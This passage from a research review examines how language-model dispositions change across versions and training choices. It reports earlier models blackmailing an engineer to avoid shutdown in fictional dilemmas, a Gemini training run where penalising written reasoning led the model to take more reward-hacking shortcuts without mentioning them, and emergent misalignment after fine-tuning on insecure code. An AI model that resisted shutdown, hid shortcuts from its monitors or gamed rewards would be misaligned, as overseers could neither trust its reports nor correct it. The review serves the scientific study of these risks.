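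Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. On this larger set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March version did better here than in the critics' test, perhaps because the critics left out numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers and multiples of 5, which are easy to recognize.

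Much of the remaining drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The researchers asked it to think step by step, but the June version usually gave only a one-word answer. When they didn't ask for steps, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

The programming results show how a disposition can change without loss of capability. The share of programs that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version added formatting marks around the code. After the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% for the earlier version. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such changes should be expected because developers fine-tune models often but rarely repeat pretraining, which gives models most of their capabilities.

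Other changes were real shifts in disposition. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them, but 27% of its opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness can't explain the difference between versions. Few studies of successive models rerun the same version as a check.

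### Findings that have lasted

Some weaknesses have persisted across several generations of models, including worse performance on unfamiliar material. In 2023, researchers found that small changes to the classic theory-of-mind stories made models fail, and Avena and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2026 when they disguised famous paradoxes. McCoy and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that models produce likely answers more easily than unlikely ones also held for OpenAI's o1.

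Models also still give in to misleading suggestions. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem as the user's opinion, accuracy fell by 11% on average. It fell by 7% when they added a flawed argument written for the purpose, and by 34% when the flawed argument came from another model. All 16 configurations lost accuracy. Unlike in the main test, step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

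| Finding | First models | Latest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models give tempting wrong answers to classic trick questions | GPT-3, 2022 | Recent commercial models, 2026 | Gone for classic questions, but disguised problems still cause errors |
| Models show human biases in decisions | GPT-3 | Several families, 2026 | Mixed, with more biases in one newer model |
| Models can't act on what others know without written reasoning | Models from 2024 | GPT-5 and later models, 2026 | No longer true of the newest models |
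| Models don't notice their own ignorance without written reasoning | Models from 2024 | All 28 models, 2026 | Lasted |
| GPT-4 guesses that numbers are prime | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | Reversed |
| GPT-4 answers opinion questions | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | Mostly stopped |
| Larger models agree more with users | Anthropic's models, 2022 | Open models, 2026 | Depends on the test |
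| Misleading suggestions lower accuracy | Assistants from 2023 | Eight models, 2026 | Lasted |
| Familiar problems are easier than altered ones | Models from early 2023 | Eight models, 2026 | Lasted |
| Likely answers are easier than unlikely ones | GPT-4, 2023 | o1, 2024 | Lasted |

Findings about which tasks are harder may hold longer than the scores themselves. Accuracy on familiar and altered problems has changed a great deal since 2023, but the familiar ones are still easier. In *CogGym* (2026), the psychology experiments that were hard for Claude Opus 4.7 were mostly hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro too, which suggests that an experiment's difficulty depends more on the task than on the model. However, these models come from the same period, so their agreement doesn't show that the next generation will find the same tasks hard. *CogBias* (2026) recommends rechecking findings about bias for each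 new model family, because the internal representations it studied did not carry over well between models.

### Why some findings last

One hypothesis is that a finding disappears when models become more capable or their developer fixes the problem, and lasts when it follows from the training objective. About half the findings in the table fit this hypothesis. Greater capability probably explains the progress on trick questions and on reasoning about what other players know. GPT-4 probably stopped giving opinions because of a deliberate change, since the June version replied that it had no personal ones. We would expect training to predict text to make models better at familiar problems and at questions with likely answers.

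Other cases fit less well. GPT-4's switch from answering "prime" to answering "not prime" was neither an improvement nor an obvious fix, and may have been a side effect of unrelated fine-tuning. Models still fail to detect gaps in their own knowledge, although predicting text doesn't clearly require this failure. Misleading suggestions still change models' answers, even though developers have tried to reduce sycophancy. Greater capability can also create errors, as when larger GPT-3 models gave tempting but wrong answers that smaller ones couldn't produce.

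The hypothesis can be tested only if researchers classify each finding as dependent on capability or on the objective before they test the next model. If they classified findings afterwards, they could attribute any that vanished to capability and any that lasted to the objective, so no result could count against the hypothesis. They would also have to know whether the objective had stayed the same, because developers now add much more reinforcement learning to text prediction than they once did.

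Some findings disappear because they never described the model's general behavior. Lin (2027) calls these "measurement phantoms" in *From Prompts to Constructs*. For example, researchers reported that GPT models had humanlike moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. If a later model gave different answers, the change might reflect only how it responds to labels. Researchers could detect this dependence on labels without waiting for a later model by testing several wordings on the original one.

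### Which findings get a second test

We can't use the table to estimate what share of findings last, because researchers don't choose at random which findings to retest. Suppose 20 of every 100 findings fail on the next generation of models. If researchers publish retests of half the findings that fail but only a tenth of those that hold, the literature will contain 10 failed retests and 8 successful ones. The published failure rate would be 56%, when the true rate is 20%.

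Researchers are most likely to repeat famous tests, which models are also most likely to have seen in training. When GPT-5 predicted how people would answer the violin question, it mentioned published research on such tests in about half of its reasoning traces. Success on a famous test may therefore be a poor guide to performance on less familiar tests of the same ability. The way researchers design new tests also favors rising scores, because a test that current models fail is more interesting to publish than one they pass, and scores that start near chance have little room to fall.

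Other selection effects make findings look more durable than they are. Researchers never retest most findings, so these stay in the literature whether or not they still hold. Retesting also becomes harder when researchers lose access to a model. Ackerman ran additional checks only on models that were still available, so part of the comparison between old and new versions can no longer be made. To get a less biased estimate of how long findings hold, researchers would need to pick findings at random from the literature and run the original tests on archived open models and their successors, with several wordings and repeated runs of each.

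## Can training choices be used to predict or change behavior?

Retesting a finding on a newer model shows whether it still holds, but developers change so much between versions that the cause of a difference is seldom clear. A harder test of a theory about training is to change one feature of the training regime, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the model's disposition changes as the theory predicts. The test is harder still if the theory must predict the size of the change as well as its direction.

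### Swapping fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, intervened on training to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that people also make. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two datasets of instructions and responses that the developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three seeds, producing 12 models. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the fine-tuning data, whereas models with the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

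The tests covered 32 biases. To test for anchoring, the researchers asked a model what level of resources it would allocate to some purpose, once directly and once after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Models built on different bases were on average 12% farther apart in their biases than models built on the same base, while different fine-tuning data made models only 4% farther apart. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned on two shared collections showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But the groups overlap a lot. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03, and random grouping 0.01.

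Knowing that the base model matters most is also not enough to predict a bias, as the original models' scores show. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
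| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models scored close to zero, and the biases appeared after fine-tuning. For the first two biases in the table, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive after the swap. So something in each base model influenced how it responded to fine-tuning, but nobody could have predicted that response from the base model's scores.

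The experiment also doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and each comes from a single pretraining run. The study varied the random seed only for fine-tuning, so some of the apparent effect of the pretraining recipe could be chance variation between pretraining runs.

Fine-tuning data can matter much more for other dispositions, as Blank and colleagues showed for sycophancy by swapping Tülu 3's preference pairs. Itzhak and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their result may not extend to preference training. To save money, they also trained a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

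### Personality scores after further pretraining

If pretraining shapes a model's dispositions, changing the training text should change them. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (March 2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as court opinions or novels, with about 69 million tokens in each. They then gave every version a personality questionnaire with about 1,000 items.

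On a five-point scale, conscientiousness scores ranged from 2.93 for the version trained on novels and Wikipedia to 3.46 for the version trained on medical papers and Wikipedia, compared with 3.25 for the original model. Extraversion fell in all 11 versions, from 3.33 in the original to between 2.91 and 3.16. Since extraversion fell with every kind of text, further training itself may have caused the drop. A version trained on more general web text would have helped to check this.

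A model that picked answers at random would average 3 on every trait, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The study's averages range from 2.75 to 3.46, with standard deviations from 1.07 to 1.58, so the answers could be mostly noise. The study reports no results from repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to features of the training text. For example, they suggest that long sentences make a model conscientious if the vocabulary is repetitive. This fits the version trained on court opinions and philosophy papers, which scored 3.30, and the one trained on novels and Wikipedia, which had the most varied vocabulary. But the medical mixture had a more varied vocabulary than the court opinions and produced the highest score. With 11 versions, five traits and five measures of language, researchers can easily find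 an explanation for any single score. They could test the explanation by writing down the rule before using it to predict the scores of a model trained on new text. Without such a test, the results don't support Wang and colleagues' hope of engineering a model's personality through its data.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. To their surprise, the assistant then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Broad misbehavior after training on a narrow fault became known as emergent misalignment.

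*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 they had registered in advance. In a control, the training data contained the same flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared.

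Nadaf repeated the comparison, whose control is very important to theories of training, on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the difference was missing and may even have reversed. A more sensitive measurement did detect a difference, with the first training step on insecure code shifting probability toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did.

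Measured rates of misalignment are unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate for the same answers changed substantially when a different model judged them, and in which a general loss of ability could be mistaken for misalignment. Different training sets can also make models misbehave in different ways, which a single rate doesn't distinguish.

### Same responses, different instruction

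Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind the security-course control as a training method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the trait they don't want it to acquire. They leave the responses unchanged and remove the instruction before testing.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction, the trained model answered in French.

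The method also works on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three training sets, although the models still learned the narrow habit that each set taught. The responses in one set only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. The instruction's content matters, since an instruction that described flawed code worked but a nearly identical one that omitted the flaws did not.

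Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the response less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose the model either shows a trait or doesn't, and shows it with probability p. For a training example that contains the trait, the loss is −log p, and a training step raises the log-odds of the trait in proportion to

1 − p

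If the model would show the trait 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is 0.10, about a tenth as strong. This calculation leaves out how much of what a model learns under the instruction carries over when the instruction is gone, which is less well understood. Some inoculated models still became misaligned when a system prompt merely mentioned writing code.

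To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. If an instruction works by making a trait unsurprising, "You are Bob" should now prevent the model from learning Spanish as a general habit, and "You are Alice" should do the same for capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, which the researchers could not explain.

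These experiments rule out any law based only on the responses a model trains on, such as "5,000 examples of insecure code raise misalignment by so much". A law based on the whole training example, including the instruction, would also fail, because "You are Bob" had this effect only on a model that had already learned about Bob. OLMo and T5 also responded in opposite ways to the same instructions. The effect of a set of data depends on how the model would have responded to the same prompts before training on it. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), this means that a formula can't add up separate contributions from the data of one stage and the earlier stages in R.

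This makes a theory of training harder to write but not impossible, since researchers can measure how improbable an example is under a given checkpoint before training on it. Shapira and colleagues' rule for RLHF similarly combines the base model's probabilities with the reward.

### Predictions before training and explanations after it

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. No theory had led them to look for it. The persona selection model, in which each response is evidence about the character who gave it, accounts for both the misalignment and the inoculation, but it was published after both results.

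Li and colleagues then tried to predict the effect from the model as it was before the harmful training. They measured how similar a prompt's internal representation was to the average of the training prompts, using

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Fine-tuning was predicted to cause more harmful answers to prompts at a short distance. In a test on 822 prompts in 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

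The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterward. They tried several learning schedules, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model with an equally low training loss. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on every detail of the training setup, which makes a law of training more plausible.

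Li and colleagues rewrote training sets in different formats. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that contained the same advice, and insecure code into answers to requests for advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A law of emergent misalignment would therefore have to account for the format of the training data as well as its content.

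They argue against the persona explanation on the grounds that distance from the training data made no difference when they simply told a model to act evil, so fine-tuning can't be the same as switching to an evil character. This is evidence against a complete switch, but weaker evidence against the persona selection model, in which the prompt also affects which character answers. Under that model, prompts that resemble the training data could bring out the bad character more often.

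Nadaf's evidence favors a persona explanation. Nadaf compared a model's internal activity when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and found a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the model with blocked directions didn't learn the narrow bad habit either, so blocking may have prevented it from learning from the fine-tuning examples at all. The experiments also cover only one model.

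Researchers first used both approaches to explain a known effect, and can now use them to predict some of its details. They can't yet predict how misaligned a new dataset will make a model, which developers would want to know before training.

### Training Claude to give reasons

Developers need to change how models tend to behave, whether or not they have a theory that explains the behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one such dilemma, earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

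They first considered three explanations for the behavior. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have spread from other training tasks. They favor the third, that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model acting on its own fell back on the way AI characters behave in fiction. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

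The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. About 10,000 such examples, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training so that the model would learn to do this without being told. The rate fell to 3%. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, keeping the instruction during training so that the model doesn't learn to show a trait without it.

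The most efficient data, which looked quite unlike the test, were conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, while reaching that rate with the earlier dilemmas had taken roughly 85 million tokens. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

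The advice data also improved results more than the dilemmas did on a separate audit of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this misbehavior.

Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call the results surprising, so these are mostly discoveries rather than confirmed predictions. They came closer to a prediction when, having concluded that the advice worked because it taught reasons, they expected documents about the constitution to help too. In a later experiment, such documents together with stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They had predicted the direction of this change but not its size. Other explanations besides teaching reasons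 also fit the results, because the rewritten responses were better in other ways and the documents gave the model new facts about Claude's character.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a result from a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

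Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), parts of which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that Google did not use for any product. Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model openly mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, so the penalty would have changed the model's writing much more than its behavior. Someone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the model was taking more.

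In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two runs are too few to show how much results vary by chance.

The behavioral selection model predicts the right direction here. The penalty applies only to shortcuts that the language model mentions, so silent ones earn more reward and we would expect them to spread. But applying this reasoning requires knowing what the grader sees. Google's developers were mistaken about which training regime they had set up, so even a correct law would have given them a wrong prediction.

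### How far the effects of training reach

Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Jack Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's results might suggest a more hopeful view, that good data can reshape a model's character in general.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that direct training on the dilemmas generalized badly, and the methods they recommend did better on an audit but did not remove all misbehavior. Emergent misalignment makes these results harder to explain, because training on bad code can affect conversations about dictators, while training on good conduct in one kind of dilemma may hardly affect behavior elsewhere. A theory of training would have to predict which lessons will generalize. Distance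 from the training prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the advice data worked well despite being so different from the test.

Effects may also fail to carry over to other training regimes. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to detect whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about pleasing its grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect. The difference could come from the amount or kind of training, or from how the test was repeated.

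Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each pressure in a reinforcement learning run makes a trait more or less common. These measurements could help explain why a trait spreads in one run but not in another. To predict whether it will spread in a future run, researchers would still need to know that run's pressures in advance.

### Runs that end in two groups

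All these comparisons assume that a difference between two models comes from the change in training and not from chance. The MultiBERTs, which differ only in random seed, were an early reason to doubt this, and Biderman and colleagues cite them as evidence that even broad findings can depend on the seed. Itzhak and colleagues saw this in fine-tuning, where some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

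Zhao and colleagues found that training runs with different seeds could split into groups that succeeded and groups that failed, so an average and a margin of error would not be enough to describe the results. Biderman and colleagues add that such groups also differ in their internal mechanisms.

Suppose a disposition behaves like this. Under some training regime, most runs produce a model that misbehaves about 5% of the time, and the rest produce one that misbehaves about 45% of the time. Let w be the share of runs in the second group. The probability that a run ends with rate b is then

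P(b | R) = (1 − w) · g₀(b) + w · g₁(b)

where g₀ is a narrow peak around 5% and g₁ a narrow peak around 45%. If w is 0.2, the average rate is 13%, although hardly any run ends there.

The average can also hide what an intervention does. The table compares two invented changes to training.

| | Low group | High group | Share in high group | Average | Chance that the best of five runs is near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
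| Original regime | 5% | 45% | 20% | 13% | over 99% |
| First change | 5% | 45% | 60% | 29% | 92% |
| Second change | 21% | 61% | 20% | 29% | 0% |

The first change makes the high group more common without changing either kind of model, while the second makes every model worse. Both raise the average to 29%, but a developer who trains five models and keeps the best would probably be safe after the first change and certainly not after the second. A useful law would have to predict the size of each group and where each one peaks.

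Small experiments can easily miss that runs fall into two groups. With w at 0.2, three runs will all fall into the same group 52% of the time, and the researchers will conclude that the seed hardly matters. If they compare one run with a change to one run without it, and the change has no effect, the runs will still fall into different groups 32% of the time. The change would then seem to have moved the rate by 40 percentage points, with an increase and a decrease equally likely.

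Researchers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer group at least once. At the price Ai2 gave for its larger Olmo 3 model, those runs would cost about $38 million. Researchers can repeat post-training much more cheaply, as Itzhak and colleagues did, but that doesn't show how chance affects pretraining.

A law that predicts a spread of outcomes is also harder to refute. A single model with a rate of 45% is possible whether w is 0.2 or 0.6. That rate is three times as probable if w is 0.6, which is only weak evidence for the higher value, and most developers release only one model from each training regime.

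## Can the theory be tested when training details are secret?

A process-level law relates a model's behavior to features of its training, such as the number of preference pairs. Leading developers publish little about those features, so critics can object that outsiders cannot test such laws on the models people use most.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from the 2025 edition's revised questions and newly added companies, but some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

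DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights but are still secretive about training. They averaged 30 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

### What each degree of openness permits

How much this secrecy matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which conclusions each kind of access supports.

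| Access | What researchers get | What they can reliably establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Text output | That a system can do something | It wrote a mathematical proof that others can check |
| Open-weight | Also the weights, all output probabilities and internal activity | How a fixed model behaves, how it compares with others and, often, which mechanisms it uses | It finds leaves a likelier stuffing for a makeshift pillow than water |
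| Fully open | Also the training data, code and checkpoints, ideally for several seeds | How training affected behavior | Changing pronouns in the training text made Pythia's choices less stereotyped |

Tests on closed models support few conclusions, partly because companies change and withdraw the models. A product such as ChatGPT may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model, and any of these could be responsible for an answer. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), someone testing a closed product doesn't know the training regime R or the seed s, and often doesn't know the whole prompt x.

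Closed products also hide most of a model's probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that lets researchers look up the probability of any answer they choose. Without these probabilities, outsiders can count how often a model stops giving a correct answer but can't measure how much probability it had assigned to that answer.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. They make an exception for studies of how products affect people, where the whole product is the right thing to test. Even open weights are not enough to test a theory of training, because they don't show how the developer produced them.

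### Why a trend across versions has no single explanation

A comparison is confounded when the cases differ in another way that could explain the result. Lin lists model versions among the things researchers can mistake for a psychological effect. Companies usually change a model's size, data and training recipe together from one generation to the next, so a trend in behavior could come from any of them.

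Suppose a company releases four models, each ten times as large as the last and trained on 50,000 more preference pairs.

| Invented model | Weights | Preference pairs | Sides with the user | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 billion | 50,000 | 50% | 0.0 |
| Version 2 | 10 billion | 100,000 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Version 3 | 100 billion | 150,000 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Version 4 | 1 trillion | 200,000 | 82% | 1.5 |

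Each tenfold increase in size may add 0.5 to the log-odds while the pairs have no effect, or each extra 50,000 pairs may add 0.5 while size has no effect. Both explanations fit all four models perfectly, as does any other combination in which the two effects add up to 0.5, such as size adding 1.0 and the pairs subtracting 0.5. A fifth version that continued the pattern, with 10 trillion weights and 250,000 pairs, wouldn't help us choose between these explanations, because they all predict a rate of 88%.

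The company could separate the two explanations by training a model that breaks the pattern. The cheapest is a copy of Version 1 trained on 200,000 pairs, since this only requires repeating the post-training of the smallest model. The copy will side with users 50% of the time if size is responsible and 82% of the time if the pairs are. A rate of 62% would mean that the pairs account for about a third of the trend. The company would need several runs of each kind to rule out chance. Outsiders can't train this model, and they usually don't know the figures in the second and third columns either.

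ChatGPT's talk of goblins shows how such a trend can mislead people. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training, but GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins dropped in March 2026 because the company withdrew the "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. An outsider who saw only the drop might have wrongly concluded that the personality's instructions were the whole cause.

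Hidden differences in training also affect comparisons of ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may outscore another only because it had more practice at that kind of test. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on tests published before the model's release than on later ones, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A new version of a model may therefore improve on an old test partly because the test was in its training data.

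### Extrapolating from open suites

Researchers can avoid confounding by using open suites of models that differ in one chosen respect, but the results are hard to apply to much larger commercial models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, and some effects, such as that of consistency training on reward hacking, disappear in larger models. Biderman and colleagues warn engineers that success at one scale may not carry over to another, and this applies equally to a theory built on small open models.

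Trott also points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers made most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. Trott proposes building more suites of models with controlled training. In the meantime, researchers can choose questions that need less information. For instance, a study of where a mechanism is located in a network doesn't necessarily need checkpoints from training.

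Even a correct law from open models is hard to apply to a closed one, because the user has to enter the closed model's size and data into the formula. Ruan and colleagues offer a partial substitute for the missing compute figure. They work out how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a model's performance:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P − b)/w

P is the model's performance on a log-odds scale, estimated from its benchmark scores. w and b are the slope and intercept of the line that relates P to compute in the Llama 2 family. If P rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in Llama 2's compute, a closed model whose P is 1.0 higher than a Llama 2 model's has 100 times that model's equivalent compute.

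This lets researchers place a closed model on the same scale as open ones. But the compute figure will be too high for a company that trains more efficiently than Meta did. The figure also leaves out the preference data that a law of sycophancy would need.

### Family trees inferred from outputs

Outsiders can also try to recover part of a model's history from its answers. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to measure how closely populations are related. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations play the part of the gene's variants. The similarity of two models is

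S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all prompts. The distance between the models is −log S.

If one model continues "olive" with "oil" 80% of the time and "tree" 20%, and a second does so 60% and 40% of the time, their similarity is 0.94 and their distance is 0.06. A third model, with rates of 10% and 90%, has a similarity of 0.35 to the first and a distance of about 1.1 from it. Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts and sampled 32 continuations of each, then used a standard algorithm to arrange the models in a tree.

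Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. They tested it on five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had published how the models were related. The method recovered the family tree exactly from mathematical prompts, but with prompts from computer code it put the root in the wrong place, though the branches were right. It also placed three small GPT-3 models close to Pythia and other models trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Yax and colleagues inferred that GPT-3 may have been trained on Common Crawl too, which fits OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3. The distances between models also predicted about half the variation in benchmark scores, even for model families left out of the fitting.

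The method works less well on the models that outsiders know least about. Only 14 of the 45 closed models accepted a bare prompt, and chat products add hidden text that distorts the comparison. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first.

Newer methods address some of these problems. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests only whether two models share a lineage. In a test on 770 pairs of public models, it detected 87.8% of related pairs from text outputs alone, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which model descends from which. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and the model's descendants inherit this increase. Using the training examples, the researchers identified 74% of parents in small trees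 of models they had made, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. But they also needed output probabilities and had to know which tasks the models had been trained on, and companies often keep both secret.

For a theory of training, a family tree is mainly useful for showing which models are related, because agreement between related models is weaker evidence. A tree can't show how many preference pairs a developer used or what the developer rewarded. Researchers build the tree from the models' behavior, so they should be careful about using it to explain that behavior. Two models may give similar answers because they share an ancestor, or because one learned from the other's outputs.

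### Disclosures by developers

Developers could settle many of these questions themselves. Many publish a system card describing how they tested each new model and what risks they found. Wan and colleagues found that companies report plenty of test results but often too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for AI scored slightly higher than others, but mostly on topics such as usage policies.

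*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an idea of what outsiders lose when developers keep training details secret. It predicted the benchmark performance of 92 open models from their size and number of training tokens. Adding other facts about their design and data improved the predictions by 3% to 28%. Models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful, a pattern nobody could look for without knowing what was in the training data. This is only a correlation, since the developers also differed in other ways.

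A single disclosure can make a theory testable. In April 2026, OpenAI published an account of why its models mentioned goblins. Anyone can now predict that models trained entirely after the company removed the reward will mention goblins less, and count the mentions to check. But OpenAI also filtered its training data, so a drop wouldn't show which change caused it.

But companies choose what to reveal. OpenAI explained a harmless, rather funny habit, and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon described a mistake in a small training run. Outsiders can't tell how many other findings companies have withheld.

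### Predicting the next version

Defenders of process-level laws can reply that companies release the trained models even when they keep the training details secret. If a law predicts what new versions will do, outsiders can publish the prediction before a release and then test it on the new model.

Researchers have begun to register their methods before the models they will test are released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this to stop researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want, since they can't adjust an analysis to suit a model that doesn't exist yet. On 25 March 2026, after testing 14 existing models, the researchers registered their methods and their rules for which future models would count. They ran the main test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and checked whether the result lasted on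 five later models. But this procedure tests whether a finding carries over to new models, which can happen without any theory of why.

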